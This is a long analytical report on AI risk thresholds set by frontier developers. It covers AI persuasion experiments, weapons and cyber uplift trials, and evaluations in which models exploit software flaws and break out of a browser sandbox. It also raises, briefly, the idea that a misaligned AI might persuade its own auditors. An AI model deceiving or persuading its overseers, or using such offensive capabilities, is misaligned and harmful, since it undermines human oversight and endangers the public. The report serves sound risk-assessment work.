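The most extensive evidence on AI persuasion comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). The researchers, based largely at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, ran four preregistered experiments between October 2025 and May 2026. The experiments included 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to be persuaded.

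In the first three experiments, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigned them to a text conversation with a human persuader, an AI persuader or, as a control, a chatbot discussing a neutral subject. Participants weren't told whether their partner was human. The persuasive conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. Participants then rated the proposal again.

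The human persuaders had strong incentives. The debaters, for example, competed for prizes of up to £1,000, and they chose the issues and did about eight hours of paid research. All of them had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The AI persuaders were models such as Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, instructed to rely on information.

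| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved over the control (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

No individual human had an estimated effect above the AI average. Of the participants who began opposed to a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the different groups of humans.

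The second experiment tested why the AI did better. Forty-three of the debaters came back for two four-hour coaching sessions, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place. They still trailed it by 4.1 points. The unrestricted AI wrote 294 words in under a second, while the debaters had averaged 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers slowed the AI down and shortened its messages to match the debaters, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

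The speed mattered because it let the AI make more claims. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation when unrestricted and about 12 when restricted. The total number of claims predicted the shift in opinion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants largely could not tell which claims were false.

In the fourth experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 and 18 canvassers from a fundraising firm asked people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence.

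When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, after a median of ten months, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The canvassers' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Neither had a detectable effect on a new donation.

#### Whether this amounts to severe harm

These results show that models already released can persuade people better than skilled humans can, at least in text between strangers. The results meet part of Google's description, since the AI's advantage held on all ten issues and in 45 of 49 subgroups. The experiments did not test high-stakes decisions or harm at severe scale. Participants were paid to hold long conversations and could give away at most £1.

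The number of people an AI reaches may limit the damage more than its persuasive skill does. If a campaign held one such conversation with a tenth of a country's adults, and the effects carried over from the experiment, average agreement across the country would be about 1.3 points higher on a 100-point scale at first and about 0.2 points higher ten months later. That might change the result of a close vote, but the changed result would meet OpenAI's definition only if it led to thousands of deaths or comparable damage. Repeated conversations might have larger effects, and Hackenburg and colleagues recommend studying them.

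Persuasion that lasts only briefly could be enough if one person's decision has large consequences. The researchers suggest that a misaligned AI system might persuade the people auditing it. They did not test this, and persuading a trained auditor to ignore evidence is a different task from changing a volunteer's view of a policy.

The evidence therefore undermines any claim that superhuman persuasion in text is still beyond AI. It doesn't show whether that level of persuasion can cause severe harm. Anyone who argues that it can needs to explain how a persuader would reach enough people, or the right few, and what harm would result.

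### Nuclear and radiological weapons

OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons to its Research Categories in 2025. Basic information about nuclear weapons design is public, but OpenAI says making a working weapon also takes extensive classified expertise, fissile material, specialised equipment and ballistics. The company can't study all of this outside a classified setting. It still trains its models to refuse dangerous requests about building weapons, and it prioritises research on nuclear risks because it expects them to be substantially more severe than radiological ones.

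If fissile material is the main obstacle to a nuclear weapon, a model that only answers questions leaves most of the difficulty in place. The minimum capability would therefore include helping someone obtain material and equipment, or helping a group that already had them. OpenAI's description of the category covers both, because it includes speeding up access to a nuclear threat "while remaining undetected". However, OpenAI sets no High or Critical level for this ability, so nobody can say whether a given model is below one.

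A model wouldn't necessarily cross OpenAI's other thresholds first. A model might help with smuggling or procurement without being able to help a novice make a pathogen. Radiological weapons need less expertise, because an attacker can scatter radioactive material with ordinary explosives, but such an attack may be less likely to cause severe harm as OpenAI defines it.

Google's CBRN levels cover nuclear and radiological weapons, but they apply to attackers with low to medium resources. A government building its first nuclear bomb would have much greater resources, so a model could save its weapons scientists years of work without meeting the definition. Google may consider that case unlikely or a matter for governments, but it gives no reason in its framework. Anthropic's current policy has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons only.

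### War between states

Anthropic comes closest to a threshold for war. Its threshold for automated research is meant for fields where fast progress could threaten international security or rapidly upset the global balance of power. This implies that the minimum for such a catastrophe is an AI system that can fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large teams of top researchers. A country with such a system might develop new weapons before its rivals could respond.

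Anthropic tests only for AI research ability, which gives early warning only if models become capable at AI research before other fields. But a model designed for aerospace engineering might greatly speed up missile development and be of little use for AI research. Such a model would fit the threshold's general description, but the tests would not detect it.

A war could also begin before any country had such a system. A government that believed a rival was a year away from a decisive advantage might attack to prevent it, even if that belief was wrong. This version of the route has no minimum capability that a developer could test for, so it could happen before a model reached any existing threshold. Diplomacy and public information about what models can do would address it better than safeguards on a model.

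Google says its levels for automated AI research mark points at which "structural risks" may become severe. The term usually refers to dangers that arise from how AI changes relations between countries, companies or other groups, rather than from one attacker or one faulty system. Google does not define the term or say whether it includes war.

### Concentration of power

A company's leaders, or a government that controlled the company, could use AI to gain power that nobody else could check. Anthropic addresses part of this danger at its threshold for automated research. It recommends that developers that reach this threshold show that even malicious insiders with the fullest access would get no significant help in causing a catastrophe. The controls should bind employees "up to and including the company's CEO". Anthropic's recommendations for its two weapons thresholds concern outside users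 and thieves, so it appears to assume that insiders become dangerous at roughly the point where AI can replace research teams.

Google is more relaxed about insiders at its misuse levels, where it considers background checks, access restrictions and similar controls sufficient for now. These controls can stop a rogue engineer, but they are less likely to stop the executives who decide how the controls work.

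Hackenburg and colleagues describe a form of power concentration that needs less capability. Persuasive AI could give an advantage to whoever can afford the best systems. Even if everyone had equal access, the companies that build the systems could gain influence by deciding which positions their models will argue for. Text from the models in the experiments was already persuasive enough for this, so the capability needed is below the automated research thresholds. The researchers add that cheap persuasion could also have the opposite effect, by helping small charities and activists compete with richer rivals.

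The two arguments concern different amounts of harm. Influence over public opinion can be unfair without being catastrophic, and it can fade or meet opposition. Seizing lasting control of a country would probably also require control over its army, police or economy. The evidence on persuasion doesn't show that current models could provide that control.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct challenge to the idea of a minimum capability. It argues that humanity could permanently lose control of its future through a series of small advances in AI, without a sudden jump in ability or an AI system plotting to take power.

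They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well today for two reasons. People influence these systems deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy. The systems also depend on human work and thought, so they have to keep people fed, educated and cooperative. Labour has received around 60% of US national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. If AI did most of the work, these systems would depend less on people, and people would have less bargaining power.

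Competition would drive the change. A firm that insisted on human oversight of every decision could lose to one that left the decisions to AI. A state that raised most of its taxes from AI companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens. Each loss of influence would make the next harder to resist, because companies could use their growing wealth to shape laws and public opinion. In the milder version, people stay rich but no longer direct the economy, while in the extreme version they can't afford land, energy or food.

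Kulveit and colleagues set no capability level at which this begins. Some of the pressure could come before AI can do the work, since people may stop training for jobs they expect it to take. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) likewise lists the competence of the AI systems as "variable" for this route. The process could therefore start with models below every current threshold.

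Completing the loss of human influence would take much more capable AI. Kulveit and colleagues expect that loss to come mainly from machines that outcompete humans in almost all of society's functions. Such systems would very probably also be able to do AI research, and so would cross the three companies' thresholds for it. A company could reasonably argue that its models would cross that threshold before the loss of influence was complete.

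The weakness of that defence is that the safeguards triggered at the threshold would not protect against this route. At its automated research threshold, Anthropic plans stronger security, detailed logs of AI development and closer checks on how its models behave. These measures address theft, misuse and misalignment, but they would not stop a well-behaved model from replacing an accountant. Kulveit and colleagues argue that making individual systems follow their designers' intentions is not enough.

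*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stalled while people were still better than AI at many jobs, employers and governments would continue to need them. Governments could also tax AI profits and share the money, although Kulveit and colleagues doubt that citizens would keep enough power to insist on it.

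Most of the remedies lie outside an AI company. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* places them largely after release, in managing how society adopts AI and making sure people can meet their needs. Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to estimate how much influence people have already lost. One possible measure is labour's share of national income, where a sustained fall from the usual 60% could be a warning that no test of a single model would provide.

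## Chemical and biological weapons: testing the claimed minimum

Each of the three companies sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, one more demanding than the other. The table fills in the five blanks for all six thresholds.

| Threshold | Who acts | Baseline | Task | Help or autonomy | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | A novice with a basic relevant technical background | Tools of 2021 | Create a known threat | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" | Terrorist attacks with known agents become significantly more likely and frequent |
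| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or the model itself | Blank | Develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or complete the full production cycle of a regulated or novel one | The model "enables" the expert, or works without human intervention | Possibly millions of deaths |
| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with, for example, an undergraduate science degree | Blank | Create or obtain a weapon, and deploy it | "Significantly help" | "Serious potential for catastrophic damages" |
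| Anthropic, CB-2 | A well-resourced team | For example, the best AI models of 2023 | Design and deploy a novel weapon | The model replaces one of perhaps hundreds of world-leading specialists | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
| Google, TCL | Attackers with low to medium resources | No generative AI | "Reference scenarios", not described | Uplift, with no amount given | Material risk of attacks with significant but not severe harm |
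| Google, CCL | Attackers with low to medium resources | No generative AI | "Reference scenarios", not described | Uplift, with no amount given | Additional expected harm at severe scale |

Most of these thresholds assume that attackers mainly lack expertise and that a model can supply it. In defining CB-2, Anthropic calls scarce human expertise "currently the primary barrier" to developing novel weapons. OpenAI defines the whole category by a model's ability to speed up and widen access to research and skills, including expert knowledge and help with laboratory work. Google is less explicit, but it expects attackers with low to medium resources to gain the most. The exception is the second half of OpenAI's Critical threshold, where the model replaces the people as well as their knowledge.

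The assumption could fail in two ways. A novice who can't tell good answers from bad ones might be unable to use a model's expert knowledge. Or the novice might learn everything the model can provide and still fail for lack of practical skill or materials.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The largest public test of the novice thresholds took place in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant hands-on experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and AI models, and 76 to use the internet alone.

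Over eight weeks, participants worked through five tasks that together model how a laboratory makes a virus from a known genetic sequence. The trial used a type of virus that does not cause disease. Staff gave safety training but no protocols or technical guidance, and participants had to choose their own materials from an inventory that included irrelevant items. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally screen conversations. Graders did not know which group each sample came from.

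The main outcome was completion of a core sequence of three tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

| Completion of the core sequence | With AI models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed by the researchers when planning | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Forecast by subject experts and skilled forecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Observed | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |

The difference between the groups was well within what chance alone could produce. But with only nine completions in total, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

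On the cell culture task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with anything from AI slightly reducing the chance of success to more than doubling it.

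The trial matches the novice thresholds unusually well. Its participants resemble the novices that OpenAI and Anthropic describe, and its internet group roughly matched the baseline that OpenAI and Google specify. The AI group could use Claude Opus 4, for which Anthropic had strengthened its safeguards the month before, and OpenAI's o3, which came out before OpenAI first rated a model High in biology. The results therefore cover one model that its developer had treated as past the threshold and one that its developer had placed below it. They don't show each model's effect separately, because participants chose freely among the models.

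None of these models turned novices into competent virologists. It is harder to say whether they gave "meaningful" help, because OpenAI doesn't define the word with a number. An uplift of 1.4 is close to the 1.5 assumed for the hypothetical Model A, which added hundreds of expected deaths a year because so many people used it.

The trial was easier than a real attack in that participants had a fully equipped laboratory, did not have to obtain materials, and never had to join the separate tasks into one project. It was harder in that they had only eight weeks, could not ask anyone for help, and had received just four hours of training in using AI. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which all three developers belong, helped fund the trial and had a representative on the advisory board, but the funders had no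 authority over the design.

Tests done on a computer have produced very different results. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices with and without AI models on eight sets of biology tasks relevant to biosecurity. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The researchers had scores from experts using only the internet for four of the sets, and novices with AI beat the experts on three of them. The models often did better alone than when novices used them, which suggests that the novices were making the results worse.

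Together, the two studies show that mid-2025 models had the knowledge and that novices could use it to answer questions, but that much less of it carried over to laboratory work. A company that relies on question-and-answer tests is therefore likely to overestimate how much its model helps a novice with laboratory work. According to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, automatically graded tests of this kind made up around 40% of Anthropic's biological risk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

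### The decisions of 2025

Anthropic ran its own trial before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), which compares seven developers, lists no such trial for the other six as of July 2025.

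The trial measured planning rather than production. A convincing plan shows that a model can organise knowledge for someone who lacks it, but not whether that person could carry out the plan. The *System card* for Opus 4 also reports tests by outside experts and a range of automated tests. From all of this evidence, Anthropic concluded that it could not rule out that Opus 4 had reached its threshold for helping people with basic scientific training.

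Anthropic therefore released Opus 4 under ASL-3 safeguards, the first of its models to need them, and later described the decision as precautionary. It had prepared to do this whatever the tests showed. In its report on activating the safeguards, Anthropic explained that it had already decided to protect its next, most advanced model, partly to be ready before the protections became necessary and partly to start improving them.

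Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, sounded more alarmed in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*. He said that Opus 4 had advised novices better than earlier models had, and that Anthropic's modelling suggested someone might be able to make a virus like the one that causes COVID. A few weeks later, novices with access to Opus 4 began the trial in Cambridge, and almost none of them completed a simplified sequence with a harmless virus. This makes it unlikely that Opus 4 enabled the typical science student to make such a weapon, but it doesn't disprove Kaplan's claim, because the trial was small and he said only that it might be possible.

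OpenAI made a similar choice in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and use software to carry out tasks. OpenAI treated the system as High for biology and chemistry as a precaution, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

Both companies thus acted before showing that a model met the definition, so neither decision is evidence that a novice with one of these models could build a weapon. Later laboratory results suggest that the companies had some margin.

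The threshold that Opus 4 triggered was also broader than today's CB-1. It covered significant help with "obtaining, producing, or deploying" a weapon, so help with any one of the three was enough. The current wording requires help both to create or obtain a weapon and to deploy it, and the weapon must have serious potential for catastrophic damage. A model useful only for planning an acquisition could have met the old definition without meeting the new one.

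### How the 2026 models came to be at CB-1

Anthropic no longer tries very hard to settle whether a new frontier model has reached CB-1. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 (the version of Mythos 5 released to the general public, with safeguards), Anthropic writes that it is difficult to say with full confidence whether a model has reached the threshold. It would treat a model this strong as CB-1 unless it found compelling evidence to the contrary.

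The automated tests support that default but do not prove it. On a set of virology questions with images, Mythos 5 scored 0.56, against an expert average of 0.221. It scored 0.77 and 0.91 on two long planning exercises, and Anthropic considers anything above 0.80 notable. Mythos 5 had mixed results on a test of whether it could evade the safety screening at companies that sell DNA, and it did not reach even the lower of Anthropic's two levels of concern.

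In July, Anthropic likewise judged a later model, Claude Opus 5, to be at CB-1 but not CB-2, and it then gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 the same protections. In June, it had judged that a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 5, would give only limited help to people who otherwise lacked the ability to develop such weapons, though it was unsure how far this held.

So the CB-1 label now reflects Anthropic's caution more than any measured effect on novices. The models have improved a great deal since the Cambridge trial, and the effect may well be larger now, but no comparable laboratory trial of 2026 models had appeared by October, so its size is unknown.

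### How Mythos 5 could help a weapons team and still miss CB-2

CB-2 concerns people with far more skill and money than a novice. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 did not cross this threshold, but that the model could probably speed up well-resourced expert teams developing novel biological weapons and "materially increase their chances of success".

The two statements are compatible because CB-2 requires the model to substitute for a world-leading specialist. Suppose, with invented figures, that a well-funded team has a 2% chance of success alone, 6% with the model and 30% with such a specialist. Tripling the team's chance is a large uplift, but the model is still below CB-2 by Anthropic's definition because the specialist would help the team much more.

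The strongest evidence that Mythos 5 might have crossed the threshold came from an exercise in planning a crop's defence against a hypothetical engineered disease. Six biologists with doctorates each worked with an expert in using language models, and each pair had 16 hours and access to Mythos 5. Three of the biologists were plant disease specialists, two of them world-leading, and the other three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist pairs beat all three specialist pairs on both scientific quality and feasibility. Independent graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

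The result is striking, but the exercise was very small. No team worked without the model, so the time saved is the graders' estimate rather than a measurement. It is also unknown whether the specialists would have won if nobody had used AI. Skill in prompting may explain some of the differences between the pairs.

Anthropic ran two further trials on harmful scenarios.

| Trial | Participants | Findings |
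|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic biological scenario | Five teams of three: a biologist with a doctorate, an operations expert and an experienced user of language models | Moderate to high uplift at most stages, weakest in acquisition and production; every plan had critical gaps |
| Novel chemical agent | Seven chemists with doctorates using the model, three using only the internet | Moderate uplift, clearly more than with the internet alone; practical obstacles remained that the model could not remove |

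It also asked specialists to test how much dangerous help they could get from the model, a method called red teaming. Several called Mythos 5 the strongest model they had evaluated, and some said it did work they would otherwise have hired a consultant to do. But they found that it rarely produced ideas they considered new and tended to propose elaborate designs rather than simpler ones that were more likely to work. Its plans were overoptimistic, and it sometimes carried out a request even after detecting a flaw in it. Some of its errors would have ruined the project if nobody had caught them.

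Anthropic treated two of these weaknesses, poor ideation and poor strategic judgement, as decisive. The reasoning is sound as far as it goes, because a world-leading specialist is valuable mostly for their ideas and strategic judgement. Its weak point is that Anthropic could not check in a laboratory whether any of the model's designs would work, so they might have been better or worse than the experts thought.

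#### The change of wording

Anthropic rewrote CB-2 two weeks before it published its assessment of Mythos 5. The old threshold covered models that could "significantly help" threat actors such as expert-backed teams with moderate resources, while the new one covers models that could "functionally substitute" for scarce expertise. Anthropic called the change a clarification, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic said in its August Risk Report that its models may give significant uplift to the relevant threat actors but do not meet the new threshold.

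The old phrase "significantly help" seems to fit that finding on its own, but the old threshold also required more harm. According to *CB Threat Models*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's policy, the old threshold referred to damage far beyond that of COVID-19, whereas the new one includes damage on the same scale. The revision therefore raised the capability required of the model but lowered the damage the weapon must be able to cause. The public evidence does not show how destructive a weapon Mythos 5 could help a team make, so it is unclear whether the model would have crossed the old threshold.

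thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, accepts the replacement of scarce experts as a reasonable main scenario but worries that Anthropic now looks at nothing else. The worry has some basis in Anthropic's own tests. Red-teamers valued Mythos 5 for speed, breadth and the ability to combine fields, and a team could gain all of those without replacing any particular specialist.

#### Whether outsiders agree

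Anthropic again found that its model, Mythos 5.1, released in September, had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, "with some uncertainty". *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment on the forum LessWrong, agrees that the model is probably below CB-2 but finds the evidence thin. Fewer than ten experts may have taken part in the human tests, with only three giving feedback on chemical weapons. No third party had checked the result, although outsiders had reviewed the model for other dangers.

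The reviewers also suspect that one automated test understated what Mythos 5.1 can do. Human participants in a biological design task had up to three hours, while the model had about $50 worth of computing. The reviewers estimate that the humans had two to ten times the model's resources, valuing their time at the wages such researchers earn. Models often do better on hard problems with more computing, so a determined team might get more out of Mythos 5.1 than Anthropic did.

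### Whether expertise is the real barrier

A long-standing objection to all of these thresholds is that a lack of information is not what stops people. Laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, skill that people learn by practice or by watching others and find hard to put into words. An attacker also needs materials, equipment and a reason to attack. If any of these is the real limit, a model could provide complete information about weapons and add little danger, and thresholds based on expertise would be too low.

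The Cambridge trial gives the objection some support. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show what a healthy cell culture looks like and how to handle it. Between the second week and the eighth, the AI group became less confident that the models were helping. Participants who used the models more were no more successful in cell culture.

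But the same trial also weakens the objection. Researchers had expected novices to find cell culture hard, because people usually learn it from a mentor. More than half of the internet group managed it with no mentor and no AI. Some tacit knowledge is evidently easier to acquire than the objection implies, although this also means that an attacker might not need a model to acquire it.

The models' most obvious failure was giving wrong information. When participants asked for help assembling DNA, the models often gave incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. A more accurate model might avoid these errors, which more practice at the bench would not have fixed. Hong and colleagues point out that newer AI tools built for biology already make fewer errors of this kind. The gap between results on computer tests and in the laboratory could therefore narrow as models improve, even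 if novices' manual skills do not.

Tacit knowledge is also a weaker defence against the teams described in CB-2 and in OpenAI's Critical threshold, because experts already have it. In the second half of the Critical threshold, automated equipment does the physical work. Hong and colleagues say their results do not cover models connected to such tools.

Getting materials is a stronger obstacle, but researchers have hardly tested it. The Cambridge trial supplied them. In Anthropic's biological trial, teams found Mythos 5 least useful for acquisition and production, yet the red-teamers listed procurement among its strengths. Both can be true, because a model can explain how to go about buying something without influencing whether a supplier agrees to sell it. That depends on laws, licences and screening by suppliers. These controls protect against novices with a good model only while they function,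 and a company that relies on them when setting its threshold does not control them.

Few people attempt biological attacks, and nothing in the evidence suggests that models give people the intent to do so. However, Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) includes biological misuse of models among the activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, none of which involved Fable or Mythos models. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they don't show how common such attempts are.

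The argument from intent is even weaker for well-resourced attackers. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* cites an American intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain active chemical and biological weapons programmes. These programmes already have the motive, laboratories and trained staff. If they lack anything, it is probably the rare specialist knowledge that CB-2 describes. The assumption that expertise is the barrier is therefore most convincing for the best-resourced attackers and least convincing for novices.

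### Too high, too low or untestable

For novices, the evidence does not suggest that OpenAI's High threshold or Anthropic's CB-1 is too high. Models that the companies placed at or just below these levels in 2025 gave novices modest help at most, and if anything the companies acted early. The claimed minimum cannot be fully tested, because the words "meaningful" and "significantly" are imprecise. A small uplift for a very large number of people also remains possible.

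OpenAI's claim about chemical weapons is much less secure than its claim about biological ones. The company uses biological tests to judge the risk from both, because it says biological weapons could do more harm. But the specialists who tested Mythos 5 rated its help with chemistry higher than the typical rating for biology. If OpenAI's models have the same profile, one could be a real help to a chemical attacker before the biological tests showed any danger.

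OpenAI's Critical threshold depends on what it means to "enable" an expert. If it means raising the expert's chances, Anthropic's description of Mythos 5 suggests that a model that capable may already qualify. If it means making possible something the expert could not otherwise do, a model could add considerable danger while remaining below Critical, though OpenAI would still require the safeguards for High. The other half of the threshold, in which a model completes the whole process without human intervention, is clear enough to test in principle. But it is far too demanding to be a minimum by itself, since a model could carry out most of the process and leave the rest to people.

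Outsiders can't test either of Google's levels, because both refer to undefined degrees of harm and to "reference scenarios" that the framework doesn't describe. The lower level does at least reduce the chance that a moderately dangerous model will go unnoticed. Neither level covers a well-funded weapons programme.

The CB-2 threshold looks too high to mark the minimum capability for its route to catastrophe. Anthropic itself judges that a model below this threshold can materially improve an expert team's chances of developing a novel weapon. The company considers the resulting risk of catastrophe low, but higher than for any previous model.

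Anthropic took precautions even though Mythos 5 was below the threshold. It launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, and it began a programme to give vetted users access to the biological abilities of Mythos 5. It plans a similar approach for a model that does reach CB-2. It would apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses and advise policymakers on detecting and responding to the threat.

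The position of the threshold matters more for theft. At CB-2, Anthropic recommends that the whole industry adopt security at roughly RAND's level 4, so that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to obtain or modify a model. Below CB-2, it recommends precautions against opportunistic theft. Anthropic acknowledges that a sophisticated and determined state could have a significant chance of getting at the unprotected biological abilities of Mythos 5, for example by stealing its weights. It does not believe that states are prioritising such attempts, or that the risk is higher than for other models on the market. But a state weapons programme is also the kind of user that Mythos 5 could help most.

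## Cyberattacks: testing the claimed minimum

A cyberattack requires no laboratory or controlled materials. Attackers use a computer both to find software flaws and to write code that exploits them, so a model can do much of the work itself. The thresholds for cyberattacks therefore depend more on what a model can do with little human help than on what it can teach a novice.

OpenAI rates a model High if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations. A model could do this by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened" (fairly well protected) targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. At this level, OpenAI worries that familiar kinds of attack could become common enough to upset the balance between attackers and defenders.

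A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold if it can build working exploits for unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human intervention, or mount a new kind of attack when given only a general goal. An exploit is code that uses a flaw to take control of a system or get at its data. OpenAI writes that the ability to exploit all software "could lead to catastrophe from unilateral actors", meaning that a group acting alone could cause one.

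Google has one cyber level, which it defines by the resulting harm and not by an ability. Anthropic has none.

| Threshold | What it implies about weaker models |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | They do not remove the bottlenecks that limit the number of ordinary cyberattacks |
| OpenAI, Critical | They do not enable one actor to cause a catastrophe with a mass of unknown flaws or a new kind of attack |
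| Google, Cyber uplift level 1 | They do not help with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm at severe scale |
| Anthropic | No claim |

OpenAI's claim about the High threshold matters more for the minimum capability than its other claim, because OpenAI can release a model below High without special protection against hackers.

OpenAI's definition of severe harm makes both claims easier to defend. The 2017 NotPetya attack, one of the most costly on record, did about $10 billion of damage by a White House estimate. An attack would have to cost 20 times as much to reach $200 billion. OpenAI also seems to plan for smaller disasters. One of the three catastrophic scenarios in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is an intrusion into international financial systems with "multibillion-dollar consequences". The other two are an exploit that spreads by itself through a widely used system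 and the disruption of critical infrastructure.

### Anthropic's case-by-case approach

Anthropic's current policy has no cyber threshold, and it is not clear why. The October 2024 version listed cyber operations among the capabilities that needed more investigation before the company could set a threshold.

In April 2026, Anthropic nevertheless restricted Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking skills, giving it only to partners who would use it for defensive security. The model could by itself find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy did not require this restriction.

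In its system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports the cyber tests separately from its verdicts on weapons and automated research. It did not train Opus 5 specifically for cyber tasks, and it attributes any skill the model has to general improvement. If that is right, a developer can't keep a model from learning to hack by leaving hacking out of its training. An Anthropic model could become a very capable hacker without crossing any of the company's other thresholds, and Anthropic would then decide at its own discretion whether to release it.

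### How OpenAI came to rate Astra Critical

OpenAI's models improved quickly in the year before the company designated Astra. One of OpenAI's tests was a set of capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player breaks into a practice system to find hidden text. GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% three months later, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). OpenAI first treated a model as High in February 2026. It has since dropped the exercises because its models score too high for the results to be informative.

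On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. The announcement, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), cited preliminary tests and expert assessments but gave no scores. OpenAI designated Astra Critical on 1 September and released it to a limited set of organisations two days later. The system card published with the release compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model that OpenAI had rated High.

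| Test | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Working out how programs function without their source code, within four tries (SRE-Bench) | 99.2% | 68.7% |
| Breaking software similar to parts of OpenAI's internal systems (Sandbox Bench) | 10 of 22 | 1 of 22 |
| Finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware (FrontierCyber) | 86 of 226 | 34 of 226 |
| The hardest challenges in FrontierCyber | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
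| Long attack scenarios, completed at least once (CyScenarioBench) | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

Astra also scored 100% on ExploitBench, which uses 41 known flaws in the part of a web browser that runs JavaScript. OpenAI suspects that the score is inflated, because Astra may have seen the flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw but succeeded with another that it remembered. OpenAI therefore built a new test from flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better than Sol, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

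The most direct evidence comes from two long trials on widely used software. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, the source code and standard research tools. They supervised it for safety but offered no ideas. Astra could direct up to 64 subagents, helper copies that work in parallel.

In the first trial, Astra took 29 hours to break out of a browser's protective sandbox and run commands on the computer underneath. The experts then found that this browser version lacked some of the usual protections. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. In the second trial, it found previously unknown flaws in a hardened operating system and gained full control from an ordinary user account within 12 hours.

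These results fit much, but not all, of OpenAI's definition of Critical. One browser and one operating system are not obviously "many" critical systems. Irregular, a security company that also tested Astra, found that the model could exploit unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases, but it saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI doesn't explain how this fits with its own trials. Irregular may have defined "hardened" more strictly or given the model less time.

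Astra also had the source code in OpenAI's trials. Attackers can read the code of open-source software, but makers of industrial control systems usually keep theirs private. The near-perfect score on SRE-Bench suggests that the lack of source code may be a smaller obstacle than it sounds.

The evidence that Astra can invent and carry out a new kind of attack is weaker. It succeeded in 59% of attempts on average in the long scenarios, but OpenAI doesn't report that any of the attacks were of a new kind. In Irregular's exercises on evading detection, Astra succeeded about half the time. An attacker who had to stay hidden in a power company's network for weeks would probably need to evade detection more reliably.

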